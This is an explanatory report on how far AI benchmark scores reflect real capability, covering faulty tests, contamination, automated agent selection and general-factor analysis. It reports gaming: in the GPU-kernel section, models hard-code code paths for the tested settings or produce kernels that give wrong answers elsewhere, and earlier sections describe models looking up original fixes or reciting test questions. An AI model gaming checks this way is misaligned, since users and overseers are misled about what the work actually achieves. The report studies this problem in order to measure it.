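The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a detail that was missing from the description. For example, one task was to change a program that draws diagrams of code, and its tests failed any solution without a function named "get_annotation", a name that did not appear in the description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

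OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark because of faulty tests and contamination, and recommended that other developers do the same.

Tests that reject correct solutions make models look worse than they are, while familiarity with a task and its answer makes them look better. Correcting only one of these problems could therefore leave a score less accurate than correcting neither.

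The faulty tests also limit how high a model can score without having seen the benchmark. The audit found about 82 bad tasks, or 16% of the 500. It looked only at tasks that were hard for o3, so the 59.4% is the rate for those tasks. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* had earlier estimated an error rate of 5 to 10%, and now carries the label "Flawed". If all 82 tasks were impossible without inside knowledge and all the others were sound, a perfect programmer who had never seen the benchmark would score about 84%.

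Models have since scored higher than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.6% on the 500 tasks, according to *When Coding Agent Benchmarks Don't Tell the Full Story* (Wondrasek, 2026), so it must have passed at least 25 of the 82 that the engineers judged faulty. The model might have guessed what some of the tests required, and some tasks may be more feasible than the engineers thought, but memorisation is an obvious explanation for other passes.

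OpenAI found signs of this in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, needed a setting named "edit_only" that the task description did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that a later version of Django had added such a setting.

To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach along the way. All three could reproduce parts of some tasks or their solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the exact line numbers of a change. GPT-5 had the solutions and could have leaked them in its questions, so OpenAI used another AI model to check for leaks.

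This is convincing evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks, but it does not show how many points that added to their scores. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate scores using only the sound ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes a possible commercial motive for retiring it, since a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. The faults in the tests are real whatever the motive, and OpenAI reported contamination in its own model too.

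OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world coding. That conclusion is reasonable for the last few points, because many of the tasks still unsolved by then could be passed only by guessing or remembering an unstated detail. It would be much less reasonable for the whole rise since 2024. Scores rose by almost 42 points, from 33.2% to 74.9%, and the 82 faulty tasks could account for at most 16 of those points. Models may have remembered details of the sound tasks too, but GPT-4o had also trained on text from the internet, so there was already some exposure at the start of the trend. Passing the tests is also a lower standard than writing code that a project would accept. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing solutions.

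OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but withdrew the recommendation five months later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. By then, scores on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the faults inflate scores. Human reviewers judged that in 9.4% of the tasks the main problem was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass.

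### Does secrecy help?

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between 52 public benchmarks and 8 private ones of similar age. They measured saturation by how closely the scores of the top five models were bunched together. If copied answers were the main reason that scores rise, the benchmarks with secret questions should have lasted much longer. A second analysis, which accounted for age, size and other features together, also found no reliable effect of secrecy. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated.

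This counts against the idea that leaked questions alone drive models to the top of benchmarks. But only 8 of the study's 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large effect from secrecy. Across the whole sample, 29 benchmarks (48%) had high or very high saturation. With 8 private benchmarks and 52 others, the two groups' saturation rates would have to differ by about 37 percentage points to stand out clearly from chance, so a smaller but still considerable effect would probably go undetected.

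Developers can sometimes see private questions, too. To test a model that runs on its developer's computers, an evaluator has to send it the questions. Truong and colleagues point out that the developer can then record them, and that they may end up in later training data. The US standards agency NIST avoids some of this risk in its face-recognition tests by withholding the test data from the companies that take part.

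Developers can imitate a private benchmark once they know its format, even if its questions stay secret. Equally fast saturation of public and private benchmarks could therefore reflect real progress on both or tuning for both. The index can't distinguish between these explanations, because it would hardly change if the top five models' scores were each inflated by 10 points.

### Inflation compared with progress between generations

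Inflation affects the trend only to the extent that it changes from one model generation to the next. A comparison from Cursor, a company that makes AI coding software, comes closest to measuring this change. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain compared models' coding scores under normal conditions with their scores when they could not look up the original fix in the project's history or on the web. Here, scores are inflated because models look up answers during the test, not because they were trained on them.

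*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) comes closer to a matched re-test. It used MaxxBench, a set of 89 tasks from the DeepSWE coding benchmark with small changes to their requirements or starting code. The table shows both sets of results.

| Model | Change to the test | Usual score | Score after the change | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Answers blocked | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.2 points |
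| Claude Opus 4.8 | Answers blocked | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.2 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Tasks altered | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Tasks altered | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 points |

Between the two Claude models, the usual score rose by 14.9 points, but the score with answers blocked rose by only 5.9. The newer model was better at the tasks, but about 60% of the apparent progress came from looking up solutions. Cursor sells its own coding models, so it has an interest in how rivals' scores look, but other evaluators also take the problem seriously. Epoch AI, for example, blocks internet access and deletes the later project history when it runs SWE-bench Verified.

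The drops for DeepSeek and Kimi are about as large as OpenAI's gain on DeepSWE from GPT-5.4 (56%) to GPT-5.5 (70%), as reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*. That 14-point gain is good evidence of real progress because, as Epoch AI explains, the benchmark's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and kept them out of public projects.

The altered tasks may be harder as well as unfamiliar, so the drops of 13 to 16 points probably overstate the inflation in scores. Kimi's score fell only 2.5 points more than DeepSeek's, which cut its lead from 8.0 points to 5.5 but left it ahead, much as the ranking held on ImageNet.

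There are also signs that contamination can grow quickly from one model release to the next. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* examined attempts at Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, for rules that appear only in the hidden tests. Such rules appeared in Kimi K3.1 Pro's attempts at 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. On a task about writing choral harmony, K3.1 Pro listed the exact note range the tests allowed for each of the four voices, although the instructions gave no ranges. These counts come from an AI judge and don't show how much contamination raised the scores.

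In the same work, a study of four base models (models before post-training) found large differences between companies. The researchers let each model keep writing after it had answered a test question, and checked whether the output included other questions from the same test with their answers. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while DeepSeek's model reproduced 9%. In one case, the Baidu model's output included a spelling mistake from the original.

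The researchers then recalculated the average scores on 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong. Baidu's model, ERNIE, lost 16.6 points and fell from first place to last. DeepSeek's model lost 1.5 points, Tencent's 1.3 and Xiaomi's 5.0. These drops overstate the inflation, because a model might have solved a recited question without having seen it. Judging by its published figures, ERNIE correctly answered about 92% of the GSM8K questions it recited and about 86% of those it didn't. The recalculation cut its GSM8K score from 91% to 17%, but the real inflation is probably much smaller. It could still be more than the 6-point difference suggests, since the model may also have trained on questions it didn't recite.

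Models somewhat below the frontier often show the largest drops. In 2024, the Mistral and Phi families had the largest drops on GSM1k. In 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 39% on SWE-bench Pro and zero on DeepSWE. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports a similar pattern between the old and new versions of its coding benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5%, while SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%. Part of this pattern arises because DeepSWE and the new FrontierCode are harder tests, and weaker models lose more when tasks get harder.

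Inflated scores make weaker models look closer to the leaders than they are, but don't affect the frontier trend. Leading models can distort that trend when they gain from leaked test material or from looking up answers, as Claude Opus 4.8 did.

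## Experiments that select AI agents on a benchmark for many rounds

Companies choose between versions of their models in private, so outsiders mostly see the scores of the versions selected. Since 2025, several research groups have run the selection process openly and recorded the rejected versions too. Most of these groups keep the language model fixed and select among versions of an agent (a model and its scaffold).

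### An agent that edits its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started from a single coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had one tool for running commands and another that could only show or overwrite whole files. The name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. The Darwin version replaces the proof with a benchmark score. Each round has four steps:

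1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes that change to its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system scores the child on coding tasks. The child joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

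1/(1 + e^(−10(score − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 40% and has none gets 0.27. The system therefore keeps returning to decent agents that it has not yet explored.

After 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, it rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the whole benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on the 50 tasks and the whole benchmark, so the 7-point gap between the final scores looks like the winner's curse.

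Many of the improvements were ordinary engineering, such as editing part of a file instead of replacing all of it. The system also learned to attempt a task several times and have a model choose the best attempt. This uses more computing power per task, which may explain some of the rise. People can also easily write a similar method by hand. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) found that every automated search it tested picked scaffolds that did worse than a simple majority vote, because the tests used to choose them were noisy.

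Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with parts of the system removed or changed:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (selection tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Greedy: the highest scorer is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive: the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

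The version without an archive kept each new agent that worked, whatever its score, so it made changes for 80 rounds with almost no selection. It gained 3 points on one benchmark and nothing on the other. Every version used the same language models, so better training can't explain the difference from the full version. This is small-scale evidence that selection itself can raise scores, although the full run also cost more, at about $22,000 compared with about $10,000.

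Greedy selection achieved about two thirds of the full system's gain. It would not have followed the lineage that led to the best SWE-bench agent, because two of that agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. On Polyglot, the full system beat greedy selection by 8 points. That difference is probably real, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but Zhang and colleagues report no repeat runs of greedy selection.

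They then tested the two winning agents with different models and on each other's benchmark.

| Agent selected on | Tested on | Starting agent | Selected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Same benchmark, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot | Same benchmark, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
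| Polyglot | Same benchmark, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |
| Polyglot | SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 24.5% |

The agent selected on SWE-bench Verified did nearly as well on Polyglot as the agent selected on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent's gains mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks or models. With the two Claude models it solved about three more tasks out of 225, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues treat both sets of results as evidence of general skill, but only the SWE-bench results support that well. The difference may arise because SWE-bench tasks involve finding and changing code across a large project, so selecting on them favours better tools that help on almost any task.

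Gains transferred better between programming languages. An agent selected only on Python tasks did far better than the starting agent on tasks in other languages, though somewhat worse than an agent selected on all the languages.

### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent that is better at coding will also be better at improving its own code. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos et al., 2025) tested this by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, the correlation was 0.29 on SWE-bench Verified tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot. For SICA, an earlier system, it was 0.44 and 0.27 respectively.

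They proposed to judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. An agent's clade-metaproductivity is the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to have when the search ends:

CMP(a) = E[highest score in the clade of a]

Nobody can know this during a search, so the system estimates it by the share of all task attempts in the clade so far that succeeded. Suppose agent A passed 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants passed 10 of 40, while agent B passed 10 of 20 and its descendants passed 26 of 40. Agent A has the higher score, 60% against 50%, but its clade's success rate is 37% and B's is 60%. Greedy selection would build on A again. The Huxley-Gödel Machine would probably build on B, though it adds some randomness so that clades with few tests can still be chosen.

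The clade estimate correlated with the best descendant's score at 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. Wang and colleagues calculated the estimate without the branch that contained the best descendant, to avoid circularity.

These figures weight each agent by the number of tests behind its estimate. Without the weights, the clade measure's lead is much smaller on SWE-bench Verified (0.51, against 0.41 and 0.44) but larger on Polyglot. A clade also has more test results than any one agent, so part of its advantage comes from having less noise. An agent's own score might predict its descendants' performance better if researchers tested the agent on more tasks.

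When Wang and colleagues used the measure for selection, with 800 task attempts for each system, the results improved a little:

| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Computing time | Polyglot | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Stopped early by errors | 25.4% | 572 CPU-hours |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 CPU-hours | 27.1% | 2,385 CPU-hours |
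| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 CPU-hours | 30.5% | 347 CPU-hours |

The new system beats the Darwin Gödel Machine by only two tasks on SWE-bench Verified. The time it saves is a much clearer gain, but a large part of that comes from a separate change. It tests agents one task at a time, so it can drop a poor one early while other agents run in parallel.

A longer run of 8,000 attempts on all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The same agent improved from 34.8% to 40.1% on 207 tasks from the related benchmark SWE-bench Lite that were not used for selection, a gain about two thirds as large in percentage points.

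The weak correlations matter in the long run because later rounds build on each winner. The breeders' formula gives the gain from one round of selection, but maximising that gain may lead to a design with little room for improvement. An AI company that always builds on its current top scorer runs the same risk. The clade measure is of limited help because it becomes useful only after the company has built on several designs.

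### Speed-ups that fail under new conditions

Greedy selection can also make a program worse outside the test. In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 tried to speed up kernels for 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography. In each round, a model rewrote the current best kernel, and the system kept the new version only if it was faster on a fixed group of settings, such as input sizes. After the last round, Gallego ran the final kernel on a setting that had not been used for selection.

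Of 65 runs, 53 produced a kernel at least 5% faster on the settings used for selection. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the improvement did not carry over to new settings. Claude Opus 4.7 made one kernel 8.1 times faster by adding code for the one parameter value that all the tests shared. With a different value, the kernel was 10% slower than the original. Gemini 3.1 Pro made a kernel 36.5 times faster, but that kernel gave wrong answers on the new setting.

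Gallego checked the cause of each failure. Nine kernels had code tuned to the tested settings, two gave wrong answers elsewhere, and three used methods that happened to suit the test data. The other two were harmless because the hardware was already near its limit on the new setting. The 30% does not include four kernels that passed because the task description had revealed the held-out setting and the model had written special code for it. When Gallego removed that information and ran the tasks again, this special code disappeared.

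Nobody had told the models to game the test. In three runs that Gallego traced in detail, speed on the tested and held-out settings rose together at first, so a check in the early rounds would have found nothing wrong. After a winning version included a shortcut, the measured score kept rising, but performance on the held-out setting fell below its starting level or the kernel failed outright.

Still, 37 of the 53 improvements carried over, including some very large ones. They might help less in a complete system. *FastKernels* (2026) found that speed-ups of up to 6.6 times shrank to at most 1.25 times when the kernels ran in a full AI system. Some shrinkage is inevitable because a faster kernel speeds up only its own share of the work. However, only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes.

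### Longer runs and trained models

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a greedy search for eight days. The search produced 99 rewrites of an agent that does machine-learning research and scored them on data the agent could not see. Seven rewrites set a new record, the last at step 85, raising the score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

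One hundred equally good agents with random scores would set about four new records after the first score. This run had seven, which can look like a steady trend, but two further runs had two and four. The average for the three runs is 4.3, almost exactly what luck would produce.

Tests on four other benchmarks are better evidence of real improvement. The final agent beat the starting agent on all four, including a weather-forecasting task unlike anything used for selection. However, the version from step 47 did best on two of the four, so the later rounds raised the selection grade without improving performance on every benchmark.

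Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents. They used the step-47 version to run three new searches and the human-designed agent to run three more. The average final grades were 0.780 and 0.782 respectively, so the test showed no sign of acceleration. *Hyperagents* (2026), a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, reports that self-improvement methods learned on robotics and paper review also helped with grading mathematics, but it does not claim that the improvement speeds itself up.

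Better use of the test results can raise scores much further. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) let an agent compare its failures across tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage. After only 24 new agents, the score on 60 Polyglot tasks rose from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 77.9% with the same number of attempts. On a sample from SWE-bench Pro, which played no part in the selection, the Mendel agent improved from 16.7% to 26.7%, but the Huxley agent fell to 13.3% despite its 27-point gain on Polyglot.

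*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mainly examines how far gains spread. They ran three self-improvement methods on six games, 18 combinations in all, and tested the agents on increasingly different tasks. They report that 16 of the 18 improved on new instances of the same game at the same difficulty, and 14 improved on harder instances. Only 9 improved on a different game that called for a similar skill, and 7 got worse. *Agent Plasticity* (2026) also found that gains in games such as chess and Go often carried over only partly to harder conditions.

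Few experiments train the model itself. In *RSI-Env* (Qu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), an agent built on Qwen3.8-27B could change both its code and its model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Each run had ten rounds of up to three hours, and each accepted version became the agent for the next round. In a run aimed at improving factual knowledge, accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 82% to 85% and then 88%. The final version's score on GPQA-Diamond fell from 65.2% to 53.0%, although its score on a mathematics contest rose. This run had no benchmark feedback, and Qu and colleagues accepted any version that worked, so it shows the side effects of narrow training more than the effects of selection. It also included only one accepted change to the code and one to the weights.

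### How far this applies to commercial models

Most of these experiments keep the model frozen, so they can improve only how an agent uses abilities the model already has. Many also begin with a deliberately simple scaffold. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain brought its agent roughly level with the best open-source agent whose results had been checked. Much of that gain may therefore have been catching up with known engineering. In its longer run, the Huxley-Gödel Machine started from a stronger agent and gained 8 points, using ten times as many task attempts as in its short run.

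Freezing the model also removes a major source of inflated scores. A scaffold can contain shortcuts, as the kernels did, but it can store far fewer memorised answers than a model's weights can. Commercial developers change the weights, so their scores could reflect both larger real gains and more inflation than the scores in these experiments.

Runs of 80 or 100 rounds contain few accepted changes, and a slow drift away from useful ability might not show up in only seven. Gains can reverse even in a short run. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) tested three runs on 86 held-out tasks. One levelled off, another ended with memories that the agent never used, and the third improved for two rounds and then got worse.

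Most of the experiments also select on the same benchmark throughout. This gives shortcuts more time to build up than if the tests changed, and it leaves little room for selection once an agent scores 93%. Commercial developers move to harder benchmarks when this happens. *Hyperagents* comes closest to this practice, since its agents kept improving after moving to a different kind of task, but it did not test a long series of such moves.

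## Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Commercial models usually improve on many benchmarks at once. Google's launch table for Gemini 3 showed the model ahead on nineteen varied benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*. Such broad gains could come from a general rise in ability or from separate work on each area.

### Finding the general factor

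In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. Researchers now analyse AI models in a similar way. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and look for a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models.

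A common method is principal component analysis. In this made-up example, the last two columns come from the analysis.

| Model | Science | Maths | Coding | General score | Maths against coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 10% | 30% | −2.0 | −0.5 |
| B | 50% | 30% | 20% | −1.2 | +1.0 |
| C | 60% | 20% | 40% | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| D | 70% | 50% | 60% | +2.0 | 0 |
| E | 80% | 40% | 50% | +1.6 | 0 |

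The general score takes four steps:

1. Rescale each benchmark so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. Model A's 40% in science becomes −1.4. Otherwise, benchmarks with widely spread scores would dominate.
2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of benchmarks. Here it is 0.8 between science and each of the others, and 0.7 between maths and coding.
3. Find the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most between models, using weights whose squares add up to 1. The weights here are 0.59 for science and 0.57 for each of the others. The sum is the model's general score.
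4. Divide the variance of the general scores by the total variance, which is 1 for each benchmark. The result is 2.53/3, so the general factor explains 84% of the variance.

Each further component describes variation that the earlier ones don't explain, and is uncorrelated with them. In the example, the next component is the difference between maths and coding, which explains 10% of the variation. Model B is better at maths than its general score would suggest, while A and C are better at coding than theirs would suggest.

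If m benchmarks all have the same correlation r with one another, the general factor explains (1 + (m − 1)r)/m of the variance. It would therefore explain a third of the variance even in three unrelated benchmarks, and chance correlations in a small table would raise that share.

In Epoch AI's data, the general factor explains about half of the variance. Every benchmark has a positive weight on it, and the weights are fairly even, with GPQA-Diamond at 0.30 and SWE-bench Verified at 0.23. When Epoch AI compared the results with random tables of the same shape, only one other component stood out, and only barely. Many models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar cases, which may have made the pattern look clearer than it is.

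Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, found that the first component explained a larger share, 70%, for 61 open models on 24 benchmarks. The next component explained 13%.

Epoch AI also compared 17 benchmarks in pairs, using rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (such as two coding tests) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as another coding test would. Because the rankings agree this closely, Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks into a single number, its Capabilities Index.

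But Epoch AI warns that the choice of models strongly affects the correlations between benchmarks. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, so a sample that covers many years gives high correlations. The correlations may be much lower among models released within a few months of one another.

### One ability or many separate efforts

In an essay from August 2026, Epoch AI gives two possible explanations for the general factor. Models may have an underlying general ability, somewhat like IQ in people, so that whatever raises it improves performance in every area. Or work in one area may do little for the others, and companies may be making sure that every release improves in many areas, for example by buying training data for each area.

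Epoch AI points out that the history of AI has examples of both patterns. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo was superhuman at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

If a general ability exists, it is unclear what it consists of. One of Epoch AI's suggestions is the length of text over which a model can keep reasoning coherently. That would help with both long proofs and long coding tasks, but would hardly matter for short factual questions.

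Scores on a task that no developer has prepared for should rise in step with other scores if a general ability drives the gains, and stay flat if the gains come from separate efforts on each task. Outsiders can't easily identify such tasks because companies don't publish their training data. Epoch AI suspects that tests attract more attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make exceptions to the general pattern look more common than they are.

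Another way to separate the explanations is to give every model the same preparation. If models differ only in how much their developers prepared them for each area, equal preparation should remove most of the differences, and the remaining rankings should be mostly noise. If they differ in general ability, rankings on different benchmarks should agree more closely than before.

### Giving every model the same preparation

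Zhang and colleagues ran this experiment on open models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, drawn from six families including Llama, Qwen and GPT-2. The 24 benchmarks were mostly multiple-choice and covered language understanding, common sense, science, mathematics and medicine. Each had at least 1,000 training examples.

For every benchmark, the researchers trained each model on that benchmark's training examples, going through them five times. They tried three learning rates and kept the version that did best on separate validation questions, which produced 1,464 trained models. They then ranked the models on the test questions and compared these rankings with those from before this training.

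Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. After the training, the average tau between benchmarks was 0.76, up from 0.52, which means that two benchmarks agreed on about 88% of model pairs on average, compared with 76% before. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that had matched the other benchmarks poorly, the average rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

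The number of important dimensions fell too:

| | General factor, original models | General factor, after equal training | Next component, after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 61 models | 70% | 86% | 7% |
| Qwen models only | 74% | 93% | 2% |

These results are hard to explain by separate efforts alone. Equal preparation made the rankings more consistent, so the models must differ in something other than preparation for particular tests. It also reduced the share of variance outside the general factor from 30% to 14%, so preparation still matters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that much of the variety in ordinary benchmark scores comes from uneven exposure during training to material similar to the benchmarks.

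The training itself might have created the agreement, so the study also measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts ordinary text. The documents were written in 2025, after every model in the study had been released. For base models, the perplexity ranking before the extra training closely matched the benchmark rankings after it, with an average tau of 0.78. This is good evidence that the training revealed a difference that was already there. For models post-trained to follow instructions, the average was only 0.51, probably because post-training makes models worse at predicting ordinary text while making them better at benchmarks.

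The models' general scores also rose with the computing power used to train them. This fits the view that more computing power and data drive the trend, and that benchmarks mainly record it. But the largest model had about 200 times as many parameters as the smallest, so differences in size were almost bound to dominate. The result is therefore less informative about frontier models, which are probably much closer in size and training, so smaller differences in skill could matter more among them.

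The experiment also measures what a model can achieve after extra training, while a commercial user gets the model as released. Two models with equal potential can perform very differently in practice if only one developer has trained its model in the user's field.

### Tasks that developers probably did not train for

Outsiders can't give commercial models the same training, so the best evidence about them comes from unusual tasks. In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* (2026), a model has to find the single best next move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game. A program produced the positions by playing random games to the middle and keeping those with only one best move. Epoch AI keeps the game, the prompts and the models' replies secret so that developers can't prepare for the test.

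Models have improved on these puzzles, although Epoch AI thinks it unlikely that anyone trained them on the game. This is evidence of a general ability, or at least of training that helps well beyond its original subject. The evidence would be stronger if the game were less like familiar ones, because practice on chess or on the standard version of the mystery game could help with the puzzles without helping with, say, medical questions.

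Rare programming languages provide a similar test. In MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, a model has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. It can run the original, read its documentation and look at examples of correct output. The model's version must produce exactly the right output on every test, including hidden ones. For the leaderboard, models rebuild each of 15 programs twice, usually once in Go, a popular language, and once in Ada, which has much less training material.

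Epoch AI found that models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones, so their programming skill does not depend on having seen huge amounts of code in the language they are using. During training, the models may have seen the programs they were later asked to rebuild, but Epoch AI found that they rebuilt several they showed no sign of having memorised and failed on some they seemed to remember. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

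A model can also get around its weakness in a programming language. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming* reports that strong agents handle unfamiliar languages by writing helper programs that generate code in those languages. When the researchers banned this, performance fell sharply. Python helper code from a Claude Opus model greatly improved two weaker models on the same problems, although it contained no solutions. A third, Claude Haiku 4.5, still did badly. The agents were applying a skill they had practised heavily to a new problem. This generality is useful, but it would not help with a task that can't be turned into ordinary programming.

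### A board game that models were slow to learn

Epoch AI also tests whether models can learn an unfamiliar task as they go. The test uses part of Earthborne Rangers, a fairly obscure card-based board game in which the player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. That part has 21 objectives and takes an experienced person two to four hours to play. A model plays it repeatedly and can keep notes from one attempt to the next.

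Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported in July that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 attempts. An expert human scored 20 out of 21, far above any of the models. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes and tried few of the possible starting decks. Even a guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives.

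Newer models started from higher scores than models from a year earlier, with GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5. But their ability to learn from repeated play had not improved during that year, even though scores on other benchmarks had kept rising. Epoch AI concluded that models were still fairly limited by what they had seen in training.

Models have improved at both since then. To measure learning, Epoch AI now compares a model's best score in the last two of ten attempts with its best score when it gets only two attempts. In July, the difference was close to zero or negative. By October, practice helped Claude Opus 5.5 complete 5 more objectives in one version of the test, and helped other frontier models complete 2 to 3 more, according to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. The best models now score above the median of the 13 people who completed the same test.

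Some of the gain in scores came from GPT-6 Astra finding a card that let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. The best human player had also found the card, and Epoch AI has since banned it. The benchmark had also been public since July, so developers could have trained on the game. Both facts make the recent scores weaker evidence of a general ability than they first appear. However, an outside audit found that the way models had to take notes and condense their records may have made them look worse at learning than they were.

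The learning results don't fit well with the idea that a single ability raises all scores at once. A skill that stays flat for a year and then improves within months looks more like a separate ability, or one that appears only after others have reached a certain level.

### Abilities that grow at different speeds

Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, looked for such differences. They first gave models parts of a standard human IQ test. Most models scored above the 98th percentile of people on verbal questions and working memory, but below the 1st percentile on visual reasoning. Many of these scores were close to the top or bottom of the scale, so the researchers then wrote 428 new questions in nine groups, some much harder than a human test would include.

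Six Gemini models were tested on these questions. The algebra questions came in two versions that used the same kind of mathematics, but one described balanced scales in words and the other showed them in pictures.

| Gemini model | Algebra in words | Algebra in pictures | Completing visual patterns | Finding what is missing from a picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Flash | 46% | 31% | 29% | 53% |
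| 1.5 Pro | 62% | 28% | 36% | 55% |
| 2.5 Flash | 87% | 69% | 53% | 53% |
| 2.5 Pro | 90% | 69% | 62% | 63% |
| 3.0 Flash | 95% | 92% | 84% | 69% |
| 3.1 Pro | 97% | 97% | 80% | 80% |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that the models' design favours language, and that more data and computing power may not be enough to fix their weakness with images. The older models' scores fit that view, but the newer models' scores mostly don't. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 38 of the 39 algebra questions right in both versions. Progress was slow throughout on only one of these tasks, finding the missing part of a picture, and even there errors fell from 23 out of 49 to 10. A series of OpenAI models from o1-mini to GPT-5.4 were similarly uneven on visual tasks.

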